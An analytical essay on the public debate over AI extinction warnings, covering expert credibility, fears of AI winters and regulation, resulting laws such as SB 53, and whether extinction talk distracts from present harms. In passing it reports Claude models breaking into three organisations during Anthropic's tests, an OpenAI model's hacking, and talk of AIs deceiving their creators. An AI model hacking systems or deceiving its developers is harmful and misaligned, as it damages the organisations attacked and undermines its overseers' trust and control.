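Coxon's posts had over 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million views for a similar message from Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, and about 1 million for one from Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg suggests that public anger about data centres had made people more receptive. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people repeat it. This can happen to true claims as easily as to false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him more than Leike or Sharma.

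### Money, publicity and a shared subculture

In 2015 critics distrusted the warnings because they came from people outside the industry. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) made the opposite objection in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, arguing that working in AI makes people less reliable commentators on it. He noted that the US senator Bernie Sanders had said one would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves were worried. Popular Science had also appealed to experts in 2015, but to reassure people.

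Coxon had little apparent financial motive. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still had equity in OpenAI, but he had just accused that company of gambling with people's lives. The charge of a financial motive fits executives better, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. It also applies to the reassurances of 2015, when Ng worked for Baidu and LeCun for Facebook, both of which were investing heavily in AI.

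A warning could help to sell AI even if the person giving it did not intend to. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, calls this "criti-hype", a term coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. The argument is that a machine that could destroy the world must be very powerful, and therefore worth an enormous investment. Seymour and Ball both accept that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say.

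If the warnings were advertising, they risked leading politicians to restrict AI. Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the danger "scary as hell", and a British MP proposed banning "out-of-control" development. The warnings may still have impressed investors, but that is a separate question from whether they were true.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised a better objection to treating Coxon as an ordinary engineer alarmed by his own work. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) says Coxon had links to effective altruism before he joined either company. Members of this movement try to work out how to do the most good, and many consider AI the greatest threat to the future. The movement's careers organisation had advised people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within. Goertzel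 concedes that Coxon is technically skilled and that his fear seems heartfelt.

If Goertzel is right about the order of events, Coxon's years in the laboratories did not cause his fear, and his work there supports it less than most reports implied. Marks's remark about senior staff has a similar weakness, because Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety and may have attracted people who were already worried. But sceptics are self-selected too. Someone who thought AI might kill everyone had a reason to avoid the field in 2015, which would have left it with a larger share of people who were not worried.

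### One standard for both

Alexander anticipated this reversal in the comments under his May 2015 post. He did not mind people distrusting AI researchers as biased, as long as they did not also distrust outsiders as ignorant, because "otherwise you've successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone". A reader replied, correctly, that both groups could be unreliable for different reasons. Few individuals had contradicted themselves, since the critics of 2026 were mostly not the sceptics of 2015. But anyone who fully accepts both objections has ruled out all testimony.

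A less drastic standard is to ask how likely people would be to say the same thing if they were wrong. Sumner applied it to the calm researchers in 2017 and was "not at all reassured", because he would have expected them to be calm even if there were hidden dangers. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that superintelligence is a serious danger at 10 per cent. If researchers would be calm 80 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 90 per cent of the time when it is not, their calm lowers the probability to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.81), or 9 per cent. The other rows of the table use the same method, and all the figures are invented.

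| What the experts say | Chance they say it if the danger is real | Chance they say it if it is not | The 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No need to worry", as they would in either case | 80% | 90% | 9% |
| "No need to worry", though they would probably notice a danger | 30% | 90% | 4% |
| "This could kill us", as many would in either case | 60% | 40% | 14% |
| "This could kill us", which they rarely say without cause | 60% | 10% | 40% |

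If Sumner's objection is right, the researchers of 2015 belong in the first row rather than the second, and if Goertzel's is right, Coxon belongs in the third rather than the fourth. Anyone who finds both objections convincing should change their view only a little, whichever group they listen to.

The same standard gives more weight to what people have seen for themselves. Ng was in a good position to know how poorly machines translated Chinese in 2015. Hubinger is in a good position to know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence, and his admission that it does not is unflattering to his employer. Neither man's job gave him comparable knowledge of what would happen in ten or a hundred years. Ball complains that Hubinger's 10 per cent seems "plucked out of thin air". Hubinger didn't explain how he reached the figure when he gave it, so it deserves about as much deference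 as Ng's estimate of hundreds of years.

Ball also objects that Coxon revealed no inside knowledge. When CNN asked how AI could lead to extinction, Coxon pointed to the recent hacking by an OpenAI model, which was public knowledge. That is little to offer after three years inside the industry, but it also means that readers can judge the argument without having to trust Coxon.

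## Fears of public backlash, overregulation and another AI winter

Many AI researchers also worried that the warnings would harm their field. Someone can share this worry and still think superintelligence is dangerous, because it concerns the effects of alarm rather than whether the alarm is justified. Inflated claims might raise expectations that AI could not meet, leading disappointed funders to withdraw. Frightened voters might push politicians to pass bad laws, and frightened students might choose other careers. By 2014 the field had already experienced the first of these problems, but not the other two.

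### What caused the winters

American funding for machine translation mostly ended after a damning official report in 1966. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report for Britain's Science Research Council, which wanted grounds to stop funding an AI laboratory in Edinburgh. The same year, Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency from funding work without a direct military use. People usually blame these events for a first AI winter. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian of computing Thomas Haigh argues that the cuts mainly hurt a few elite laboratories. Membership of the main AI interest group grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978.

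Haigh accepts that the collapse of the late 1980s was real, and describes it in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. Companies had rushed to buy expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. The computer maker DEC boasted that two such systems saved it more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it employed 59 technical staff to maintain its systems, which few companies could afford. The Pentagon's agency gave up its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. No AI researcher won a Turing Award between 1995 and 2010.

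Some researchers had foreseen this. At the field's main American conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which companies lost interest, funding vanished and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects". *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains the transcript. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at Science, told the same audience that the public had "exaggerated fears" as well as exaggerated hopes. People feared surveillance, losing their jobs and becoming cogs in a machine. He saw no point in dismissing them as neurotic, and urged researchers to take a position on these problems. Roger Schank, also of Yale, thought public opinion didn't matter. He expected trouble when large companies complained to the government that the millions they had spent on AI had produced nothing.

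Schank was closer to what happened. In Haigh's account, officials and executives withdrew their money mainly because AI had delivered too little, and public fear of what it might do played no part. *AI Winter Sets In*, an article in Ng's newsletter The Batch, blames "spikes in public skepticism", but being sceptical of AI is almost the opposite of fearing it.

The winters therefore gave researchers good reason to fear hype. That reason applied to warnings about superintelligence only to the extent that they were hype, which they partly were, since they described machines far beyond anything that existed. Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical* reproduces an interview in which LeCun said AI had gone through its winters "because people claimed things they couldn't deliver", and that he disliked hearing that deep learning "works just like the brain". The worry persisted in December 2019,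 when a blog post, *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"*, recommended the 1984 transcript as a description of how many AI researchers felt.

### What researchers said about alarm

One reason Etzioni gave for speaking out was his fear of bad law. Replying to Musk and Hawking in December 2014, he warned that if "unjustified fears lead us to constrain AI", people could lose life-saving advances (quoted in UW CSE, *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence*, 2014). Michael Littman wrote the following month that "we cannot let fear dominate the conversation or guide AI research" (quoted in Polhemus, *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*, 2015).

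Even the Puerto Rico open letter was partly an attempt to calm people down. Bart Selman, who contributed to it, told Popular Science that it was meant to reduce the hysteria in the press and draw attention to nearer problems. Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, said the institute had wanted to show that AI researchers were "responsible people". She was alarmed that reporters wrote almost entirely about superintelligence. But Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) ends with a correction, made after Musk announced his $10 million for research, in which the magazine admitted that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

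The best-known attack on alarm about AI came from outside the research community. On 19 January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) gave its annual Luddite Award, named after the English workers who smashed textile machinery, to "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries" including Musk and Hawking. They had won 27 per cent of a public vote among ten nominees. ACM Ubiquity's blog post *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* called the prize "dumb". Robert Atkinson, the foundation's president, said that talk of doomsday "spooks policymakers and the public" and was likely to erode support for research (ITIF, 2016). He also said it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much in advancing AI as Musk. This rather weakens his case, because Musk's fears had evidently not stopped him from investing.

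The argument became more specific in July 2017, when Musk urged American state governors to regulate AI before it was too late. In Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, Etzioni said that "AI needs regulation like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". Axios reported that Brooks suggested starting with "the self-driving system on his Teslas". In Inverse's *A.I. Scientists to Elon Musk*, Subbarao Kambhampati, then president of the field's main professional association, said that Musk's "megaphone" was distorting public debate, though he couldn't object to a few people thinking about superintelligence. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales also called Musk alarmist, but he agreed that governments should start regulating and wanted them to begin with "the stupid AI we have today".

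### Etzioni's rules

Within two months of his remark about the Pacific, Etzioni was proposing regulation himself. In the New York Times, Etzioni (2017), in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, argued that slowing research would let China overtake the United States, and offered three rules for AI systems instead:

- A system must obey all the laws that apply to its human operator.
- It must disclose that it is not human.
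- It must not keep or reveal confidential information without permission from the source.

In a later version, *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?* in Communications of the ACM, he added that nobody should turn AI into a weapon and that AI must not increase existing bias. He still opposed a new regulator and wanted existing agencies to enforce the rules. He said he wanted to prevent laws made as "a knee-jerk response to a popular outcry" that Musk and other alarmists had stirred up.

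All this depends on regulating the uses of AI and leaving research alone. Etzioni and the sociologist Amitai Etzioni defended that division in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. They argued that general limits would delay benefits such as cancer detection, while the threat from superintelligence was "still too speculative". *Eyes on AI*, a reply in the same magazine, agreed that existential risk did not justify restricting the whole field, but said the Etzionis had greatly understated the need for oversight. Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark (2017), writing for the Future of Life Institute, pointed out that governments usually regulate food, drugs and aircraft only after something has gone wrong, and that many people would prefer not to wait for that with AI.

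Ng later used the same division between technology and applications in his Senate statement, where he compared regulating large AI models to regulating powerful electric motors. A motor does nothing until somebody builds it into a blender or a car, he argued, so it makes sense to regulate the blender and the car. But the Claude models that broke into three organisations in 2026 did so during Anthropic's own tests, when they were still technology by Ng's definition, so rules for applications would not have covered the break-ins. Etzioni's first rule would do slightly better, since it would hold the company responsible afterwards.

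### Stated reasons and suspected motives

These statements are good evidence that some researchers feared the effects of alarm, but not that anyone denied the risk for that reason. According to Scientific American, as quoted in Boing Boing's *Artificial intelligence won't destroy the human race anytime soon* (2016), one goal of Etzioni's institute was "to counter messages" that AI could menace humanity, but people also counter messages because they think they are false.

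In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, asked whether scepticism about superintelligence could become a political tool, as doubt about the link between smoking and cancer had been for tobacco companies. He found no campaign like the tobacco companies'. The sceptics were not buying advertisements, and they were not attacking their opponents personally, with exceptions such as the insult to Bostrom that Etzioni had quoted.

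Baum saw only "hints" that some academics played down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation and funding, and that some executives did so to avoid regulation. He cited another writer's guess about the motives of Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, but acknowledged that it might be only conjecture. He also thought the funding motive had probably weakened, because AI's successes were by then obvious and its researchers had no trouble finding work. His paper is useful for identifying who would gain from doubt about superintelligence, but it contains little evidence that anyone expressed doubt for that reason. Baum took no side on whether the sceptics were right, and they could be right even if they had a motive to reassure people.

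### Money, students and public opinion

The loss of investment that Atkinson feared did not happen. In November 2026, two months after Hubinger's warning about extinction, Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public, roughly 160 times what Google had reportedly paid for DeepMind. There is no sign that investors would have paid even more without the warnings, though they might have.

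Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued, like the "criti-hype" argument, that talk of AI doom has the opposite effect. Its explanation was that such talk makes countries compete to build an all-powerful machine, which "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Investment did rise enormously, but it would probably have risen anyway, because the technology worked and people paid for it.

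Ng's evidence about students is thin. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, his 2023 Halloween letter in The Batch, he wrote that some high school students were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might cause extinction and "don't want to be a part of that". The students were taking courses designed by a company his investment fund had backed. He didn't say how many felt this way, or whether any had changed their plans. The field did not run short of people. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, received about 1,800 papers in 2015 and more than 21,000 in 2025. The warnings may have kept some students away, but they probably drew others in through the effective altruists' career advice.

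The public became more worried. The Pew Research Center found that 37 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, 52 per cent in 2023 and 50 per cent in 2025. Most of the increase came between December 2022 and August 2023. In those months ChatGPT became popular and hundreds of researchers and executives signed the statement on extinction, so the timing does not show how much of the increase was due to the warnings and how much to the product. Many of the concerns Pew recorded were not about extinction. In 2025 half of Americans expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 5 per cent expected it to make them better.

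### Pulling up the ladder

In 2015 the sceptics feared that alarm about AI would lead to regulation that hurt the industry. By 2023 some of them were accusing the industry's largest companies of spreading alarm to get rules that would hold back their competitors. The computer scientist Jeremy Straub had already written in The Conversation in October 2017 (*Does regulating artificial intelligence save humanity or just stifle innovation?*) that large companies might benefit most from rules on AI, because they were used to dealing with regulation and startups were not.

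Ng also claimed that companies were doing this deliberately. He told the Senate forum in December 2023 that some large companies were "interested in hyping up fear" to obtain licensing or reporting requirements that would "pull up the ladder" behind them, especially against free open-source software. He granted that some people who warned of extinction were sincere. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Ng repeated the charge on Bloomberg TV on 17 September 2026 and called the warnings "much more science fiction than science". Constantin (*Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, 2026) reports that The Next Web examined the posts that followed Coxon's and found people imitating one another, not a coordinated campaign. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) adds that Hinton, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive had been giving similar odds of disaster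 for some time, which makes a publicity stunt before the share sale less likely.

The companies' requests to governments are better evidence than their tone. Ng's best example is Sam Altman of OpenAI telling the Senate in May 2023 that an agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability. Altman also said that the rules should exempt small companies and open-source projects, though a large company would presumably say so whatever its motives.

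Since then the largest companies have mostly opposed binding rules. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Ng all opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the most expensive models. In 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to shield AI companies from state laws, and its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that had more than $100 million to campaign against strict regulation. This does not fully refute the charge, because a company might want federal licensing and still dislike being sued by California. But companies that expected SB 1047 to protect them from competitors would have had little reason to fight it.

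Anthropic fits Ng's account better, because it warns about extinction and also supports some regulation. It asked for changes to SB 1047 and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and it endorsed SB 53, the law that California passed the following year. SB 53 mainly required things Anthropic already did, so the company gave up little by supporting it. However, most of the duties in SB 53 fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as they do under New York's RAISE Act. A startup with 100 users, Ng's own example of a company that rules should spare, would have almost nothing to do under either law, so neither is well suited to keeping out newcomers.

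### The laws that governments made

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, with duties phased in | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Would have required safety plans and a way to shut a model down fully |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
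| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Government access to leading models up to 30 days before release |

SB 1047 is the clearest case of risk warnings influencing legislation. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction. The bill is also the best example of political resistance to such warnings. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it partly because it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings, an objection close to Ng's argument about motors. SB 53 kept the idea of catastrophic risk, including a model that escapes its developer's control, but dropped the shutdown requirement.

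The warnings mattered less in Europe. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal mostly addressed uses of AI such as hiring and policing, and negotiators added the rules for general-purpose models later. Constantin points out that one paragraph of the final text lists loss of control beside the engineering risks that Ng wants governments to prioritise. Her conclusion that Europe had "settled the argument in law" goes too far. The paragraph is a recital, which explains the purpose of a law but imposes no duties by itself, and legislators can list a risk without agreeing on how likely it is.

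None of these laws has visibly slowed AI. SB 53 was in force during the acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic. The laws cost money to obey, and some small companies may suffer from rules that nobody has studied yet. But the laws are far from the panic legislation that Etzioni and Atkinson feared.

The United States came closer to that in June 2026, though not through a law. The executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. A government that can do this has much of the power that licensing would give it. The administration used that power against a large company that had warned about the risk and supported regulation, which one would not expect from Ng's theory. As of early November the administration was refusing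 to release information about how the voluntary framework worked, so outsiders could not tell how much fear of superintelligence had influenced it.

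## The argument that extinction talk distracts from present harms

While Etzioni and Atkinson worried about how alarm would affect AI research, other critics were concerned about the people AI was already harming. They argued that talk of extinction drew attention away from discrimination, weapons and lost jobs. Someone can hold this view without ruling out superintelligence, but it depends on extinction talk having that effect, and for years hardly anyone tested whether it did.

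### What the critics wanted people to notice

Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, made this argument in a 2016 New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She wrote that warnings from people such as Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars, but that this "hand-wringing" distracted from real problems. In her view, engineers were building sexism and racism into the algorithms that categorise people and decide which advertisements they see. Baum (2016) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that many others in AI had also received the focus on superintelligence poorly.

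That October, Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo made the more specific complaint in Nature that hospitals, courts and lenders were already using AI, but nobody had an agreed method for studying its lasting effects on people. Journalists at ProPublica had found that software used by judges to predict reoffending wrongly flagged black defendants at almost twice the rate of white ones. In Chicago, a study found that an algorithm for picking out people likely to be involved in a shooting made the police more likely to target them but did not reduce crime. Crawford and Calo wanted funders to pay for "social-systems analysis", which would bring in law, sociology and anthropology. They complained that thought experiments, including Bostrom's and the one about whom a driverless car should kill, had dominated public debate. They called such experiments valuable but said they were not enough.

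Ng told a Stanford business school audience that hype about evil AI was helping to "whitewash" job displacement, which he considered a much more serious issue that Silicon Valley had to own up to (Lynch, 2017). He wanted the government to pay unemployed people to study.

In their 2019 Scientific American essay on why machines would have no urge to dominate, LeCun and Zador wrote that worry about the Terminator distracted people from new kinds of warfare, economic disruption and growing inequality. They thought it also distracted people from AI's "most exciting benefits", a complaint Crawford had not made.

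The argument reached its largest audience in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of ever larger language models, from bias to energy use. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the paper and by then chief ethical scientist at Hugging Face, told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Her co-authors Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender criticised the letter on Twitter.

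These critics agreed on little else, and they disagreed about what people should discuss instead of extinction. Ng expected AI to transform almost every industry, and he welcomed this. Crawford and Calo wanted society to be able to decide that some systems should not exist. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, also warned against letting speculation crowd out current problems, although Meta was one of the companies that Gebru and Bender most distrusted.

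### What would count as a distraction

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the argument into premises. The argument is that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not yet exist, and that these effects keep people from dealing with present harms. The team found little evidence for most of these steps. ChatGPT, for example, is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. One of the team works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

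A simpler test is whether present harms have lost public attention, lawmakers' time, research money or talented people. Their share of any of these can fall without the amount falling. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends 100 hours a year on AI, all of them on present harms. Warnings about extinction then persuade it to spend 160 hours, 50 of them on extinction. Present harms now get only about two thirds of the time, but they get 110 hours instead of 100. If the total had risen only to 120 hours, with 50 still spent on extinction, present harms would have got 70, and the critics would have been right.

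### The experiments on public attention

Public attention is the easiest of the four to study by experiment. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read five news headlines, each with the article's opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same for every topic.

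Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If extinction talk distracts people, those who read the extinction headlines should have given present harms lower ratings than the control group did. The table shows the difference between the two groups. The last column shows roughly how often chance alone would produce a difference that large, adjusted for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested.

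| What people rated about present harms | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 (3,000 Americans) | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 (4,800 Americans) | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
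| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, on the five-point scale. But in six of the seven rows, they raised concern about present harms slightly or left it about the same.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second study, which the critics would predict and which falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third study partly to see whether their earlier results would replicate, and this drop did not. The third study's figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so they are compatible with a drop of about 0.2 but not 0.4. In every group of that study, participants also thought AI more capable of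 causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" happening at the expense of alertness to present ones. Her claim fits the evidence better, because participants read five headlines once and answered questions straight away, while the critics were worried about years of coverage.

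Participants could also give both kinds of risk the highest rating, but an editor has limited space on the front page and a minister may have time for only one bill. The experiments therefore provide very little evidence about how institutions divide their attention. The public could remain worried about biased algorithms while the people who set budgets and agendas focused on extinction.

Warnings of extinction may not even hold the public's attention very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They concluded that concern about AI rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, while warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public pressure. If they are right, people who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk more about present harms.

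### Lawmakers' time

The critics can point to one clear case in which extinction got more official attention than present harms. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle the other harms. The House of Lords did not rule out a catastrophe, but it later took up the critics' argument, saying that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

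Governments' actions show much less sign of distraction. President Biden's executive order on AI came out five months after the 2023 statement on extinction, and it covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job loss. (President Trump revoked it in January 2025.) In California, as Swoboda and colleagues point out, Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk. A government distracted by extinction talk would more likely have done the reverse. California and New York have since passed laws that are mainly about catastrophic risk. The people who drafted them could have been working on something else, but nobody has shown what that would have been.

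Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. One was about journalism and another about election deepfakes. None had extinction in its title, though witnesses could have raised it at any of them. Leach was more concerned that the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry and influenced what senators thought the government could reasonably do. If so, companies may have kept some present harms off the agenda by testifying, whether or not anyone mentioned extinction.

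Ng's version of the argument is weaker now, because politicians talk a great deal about job losses. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how members of 33 parliaments discuss AI and work, found that 53 per cent of what they said about threats concerned the loss of jobs and income. Less than 20 per cent concerned control over people at work, including through software that monitors and manages them. The study covered only debates about work, so it cannot show whether extinction gets more time than jobs. But its findings raise the possibility that a large future harm can overshadow a smaller present one, even among the harms that critics of extinction talk want discussed.

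### Research money and talent

The evidence that concern about superintelligence took money from research on present harms is poor. Crawford's "millions" show that people worried about superintelligence raised funds, and Marcus (2026) guesses in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that they may have received close to a billion dollars by now. Neither figure shows that the money would otherwise have gone to studying discrimination. Much of it came from donors who gave because they feared extinction, and who might otherwise have spent it on pandemics or not given it at all.

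A few grants suggest that work on present harms did not immediately lose funding. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's research institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, shortly after the statement on extinction. Over the same period, its support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from about $110,000 a year to $440,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations plan their grants months ahead, and the groups they fund might have received more without the talk of extinction. Nobody seems to have done a similar comparison for government research budgets.

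The best evidence about talent is a count of papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 6,442 about safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 were only about safety, 2,959 only about ethics, and 609 about both. Research on ethics had evidently not disappeared. Ethics researchers also did not face a huge rival field devoted to extinction, because the "safety" papers included much work on security and on errors in ordinary systems.

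The count does not track individual researchers, so it cannot show whether anyone left one field for the other. The two fields together made up only about 6 per cent of the papers, so a student who took up safety research in those years may well have left ordinary machine learning rather than research on bias.

Roytburg and Miller's main finding was that the two groups rarely work together. About 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one group, and 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the groups. Even if neither group takes anything away from the other, they may be missing results they could both use.

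### Shared causes and shared remedies

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that the split between the two concerns is a mistake. In their view, people worried about the distant future should care about present problems, because the policies and research habits that form now will affect what happens later. People working on present problems could use the other group's forecasts.

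Crawford and Calo had already described a case that could interest both groups. A program for predicting which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia worked well in most situations, but it recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma made pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who had needed further treatment. What the program learned from the records differed from what the doctors wanted it to learn, and Russell fears much the same mismatch in a system too powerful for anyone to correct. Better ways of finding these errors would help patients now and might help with his problem later, though doctors can overrule a pneumonia program, which may not be possible with the system he fears.

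Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, object that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme. Today's algorithms, for example, could entrench inequality for generations, a long-term effect of a near-term technology. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers have neglected such cases because neither the near-term nor the long-term camp sees them as its concern. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) goes further and argues that present harms could make other existential risks worse. Disinformation could, for instance, lead people to refuse a vaccine during a severe pandemic.

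Bengio, who had worked on the social effects of AI for years, says that the same regulations can cover all these risks. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, he compared choosing between them to choosing between cutting carbon emissions and adapting to a warmer climate, when people obviously have to do both. He called the distraction claim "not an honest argument". That charge is unfair to critics such as Margaret Mitchell, because governments have to divide a limited budget between cutting emissions and building sea walls, and someone whose house is flooding can reasonably complain about how they divide it.

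The EU AI Act covers both kinds of risk, with rules for uses such as hiring and duties for developers of the most capable models, so legislators need not choose between them. Regulators may still have to prioritize one, because they have limited staff to enforce the law. Some remedies also help with only one kind of risk. Swoboda and colleagues concede that removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction.

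Others have proposed ways for the two camps to cooperate without settling their differences. *Bridging the gap* recommends what lawyers call an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons. Both camps might want companies to report serious accidents, one to protect the victims and the other to get early warning of something worse. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, suggested instead distinguishing people who build AI for its intellectual interest from people who care about its effects on society, which would make Crawford and Bostrom allies. Roytburg and Miller's figures suggest that few researchers had taken up either idea by 2025.

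The dispute may persist partly because the two sides disagree about how large the risk is. If Ng's estimate of one in ten million is right, almost any time spent on extinction is wasted, even if it takes no attention or money away from present harms. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent could just as easily complain that deepfakes are distracting people from extinction. Better evidence about where headlines and grants go would not settle this disagreement.

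### The argument in 2025 and 2026

The complaint resurfaced at NeurIPS in San Diego in December 2025. Alex Reisner of The Atlantic wrote that many developers there were thinking about AI's tangible problems, while imagined ones dominated public conversation. Reisner's main example was Bengio, who had talked about AIs that might deceive their creators and powerful people who might use AI to influence public opinion, but had not mentioned that fake videos were already influencing it. Landymore summarises the article in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating*. The omission is weak evidence that Bengio neglects present harms, particularly given his record, but it is a fair example of the habit Reisner described.

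The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a keynote speech called "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?" at the same conference. When someone in the audience objected that researchers already knew about problems such as addiction to chatbots, she replied, "I keep seeing people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction." Ng had complained in 2017 that talk of evil AI was hiding job losses, but eight years later Tufekci was complaining that talk of unemployment and extinction was hiding other problems.

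In September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon's announcement, Gary Marcus repeated the older charge that alarm attracts investment. He accepted that AI was already doing harm and carried real risks, but he thought a decade of "Doomer" talk had made things worse by making the leading companies richer and more powerful. He also said that none of the safety research the "Doomers" had funded had produced a working solution to the central problem.

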